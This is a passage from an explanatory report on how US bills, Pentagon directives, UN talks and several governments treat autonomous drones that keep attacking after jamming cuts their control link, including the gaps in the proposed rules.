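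The bill also requires "fail-safe mechanisms", but uses the term to mean mechanisms that let people take manual control. The committee drew partly on Senator Mark Kelly's proposal, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), which requires such mechanisms for autonomous systems that are "degraded, jammed, spoofed, or under adversarial attack".

Manual control is a sensible remedy when jamming or spoofing affects only satellite navigation, because a pilot who still has video can take over. It can't work when jamming has cut the control link. Kelly's bill allows for this by applying its requirements only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could argue that manual control isn't appropriate for a one-way drone meant to fly beyond radio range.

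Kelly's stronger provision would require the Pentagon's chief weapons tester to certify any weapon able to choose and attack targets without supervision before it could be fielded. As part of the checks, an independent team would attack the weapon with jamming, spoofing and disrupted communications. The committee's bill also gives the tester's office a larger role, although the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

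The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff's bill (the HALO Act), would restore the clause that the Pentagon deleted, this time as law instead of department policy. It would cover autonomous as well as semi-autonomous weapons. If an uncrewed weapon lost communications, the bill would bar it from selecting and attacking any target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

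| Text | Status | Finishing an attack on a selected target | Searching for a new target after losing the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 directive | Replaced in 2023 | Allowed | Needed senior approval or a waiver |
| 2023 directive | Latest public version | Allowed | Needs senior review unless exempt or waived |
| Kelly's bill | Sent to committee in June 2026 | Allowed | Allowed if the chief tester certifies the weapon |
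| Schiff's bill | Sent to committee in June 2026 | Allowed | Forbidden |

Schiff's clause has two possible gaps. It bars attacks on "general classes or specific types of targets" that no operator has selected, which could imply that an operator may select a whole class in advance. A drone set to attack any T-72 could then arguably keep searching for one. But that reading would defeat much of the clause's purpose, and other parts of the bill require a set time, area and list of potential targets. The second possible gap is that the clause applies when communications degrade or fail. It isn't clear that this would cover a weapon with no communications link to begin with, such as the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, which had no antenna.

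The Arms Control Association's summary of the committee's bill mentions no equivalent to Schiff's clause. The committee sent the bill, the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), to the full Senate on 15 June. The bill could still change in October, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the armed services committees of both chambers.

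Putting the directive into law would make it harder for a president to weaken but would also preserve its vague terms. One expert, Tsotniashvili, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that the step was necessary but insufficient, and that without more specific rules human oversight could become "ceremonial". One such rule could cover what a drone does when it loses communications, which testers can check by jamming it.

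### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that also limits scattered mines. In 2023 the UN called for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Just Security wrote in July 2026 that governments had not met the talks' main goals, partly because they disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

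By early 2023 more than 70 countries wanted a new treaty, according to Human Rights Watch. The United States opposed one, and its 2021 proposal for a voluntary code of conduct attracted little support. The talks proceed by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. The UN General Assembly votes by majority, and in December 2024 it backed further discussions by 166 votes to 3, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. Assembly resolutions don't create binding rules for weapons.

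The proposals in Geneva mostly address jammed drones indirectly. The principles that governments agreed in 2019 list hacking and data spoofing among the risks to consider when developing weapons, but include no rule on lost communication links. In 2023 the group of government experts running the talks agreed that states should, where necessary, limit a weapon's types of target and the duration, area and scale of its operation. A jammed drone can follow such limits by itself if it knows the time and its position.

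Proposals on deactivation differ in whether they would work under jamming. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, recommended that people be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene in time and deactivate them, which requires a working communications link. A group of states including the United States and Britain suggested self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanisms, which can work without a link. A treaty that required only a remote off switch would therefore not stop a drone that keeps attacking after an enemy has jammed it.

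Enforcement would be difficult either way. An inspector can check whether a mine has a backup battery that runs down, but a drone's default may be set in software. A government could show inspectors a drone that lands when jammed, then change the setting when a war starts. Examining wrecks could reveal some violations, as it did in Zaporizhzhia, but only after the attacks.

The experts' mandate was to prepare the elements of a possible agreement for the treaty's review conference in November 2026. A protocol adopted there could not bind any state immediately, because protocols to this treaty take effect six months after 20 states have accepted them. For now, the only binding international limits on a jammed drone are the general laws of war.

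### What other governments say and do

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can be supervision in real time or limits set on the weapon in advance. A British drone could therefore continue its attack after losing its link if someone had set suitable limits before launch.

Britain has had a weapon of this kind since 2005, when the Brimstone missile entered service. Brimstone can search a set area for armoured vehicles on its own, using radar, and destroy itself if it finds none. The Royal Air Force later added laser guidance so that crews could pick individual targets, which mattered in Afghanistan because civilians were often nearby.

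China has proposed banning only what it calls unacceptable autonomous weapons. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it listed five features of these weapons: lethality, a complete lack of human control throughout the task, no way to stop them once they have started, indiscriminate effects and the ability to evolve by learning. If a weapon needs all five to qualify, almost any real drone would escape the ban. Nobody can stop a jammed drone that can't be recalled, but if a person chose its target, it didn't completely lack human control.

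In 2022 China added that acceptable autonomous weapons must always remain under human control and that people must be able to suspend them at any time. Taken literally, this is stricter than the American directive, because nobody can suspend a jammed drone from a distance. But it is a negotiating position, and the Chinese armed forces publish too little about their drones for outsiders to know whether they follow it.

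Israel opposes a new treaty on autonomous weapons and argues that existing law, together with appropriate human judgment, is enough. It has also said that these weapons could help armies follow the law by being more precise. Israel exports both the Harpy, which attacks radars without an operator's approval, and the Hero-400, whose operator can call off a strike. This makes it hard to infer from its weapons a national rule on what a drone should do when it loses its link.

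Russia also says that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide for itself how to keep control of its weapons. In the UN talks it has said that control could include limits on targets, time and area, and the ability to intervene. Ukrainian accounts of the V2U and the Zaporizhzhia attack suggest that Russian forces are nevertheless testing drones that leave the final choice of target to software. If Beskrestnov's account of 2 December is right, Russia also changed what its drones do over Kyiv within about a month of Ukraine jamming their radio links, 12 years after diplomats began talks in Geneva.

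Ukraine has the strongest practical reasons to let jammed drones keep attacking, and it has published few rules on this. In 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then its minister for digital transformation, called fully autonomous drones a logical and inevitable next step. Practice has so far been more cautious: pilots choose most targets, manufacturers say they don't trust AI to tell soldiers from civilians, and Ukraine reportedly decided not to use the HX-2's automatic target recognition. Ministries, units and companies made these choices, so Ukraine could reverse them quickly if jamming got worse or it ran short of pilots.
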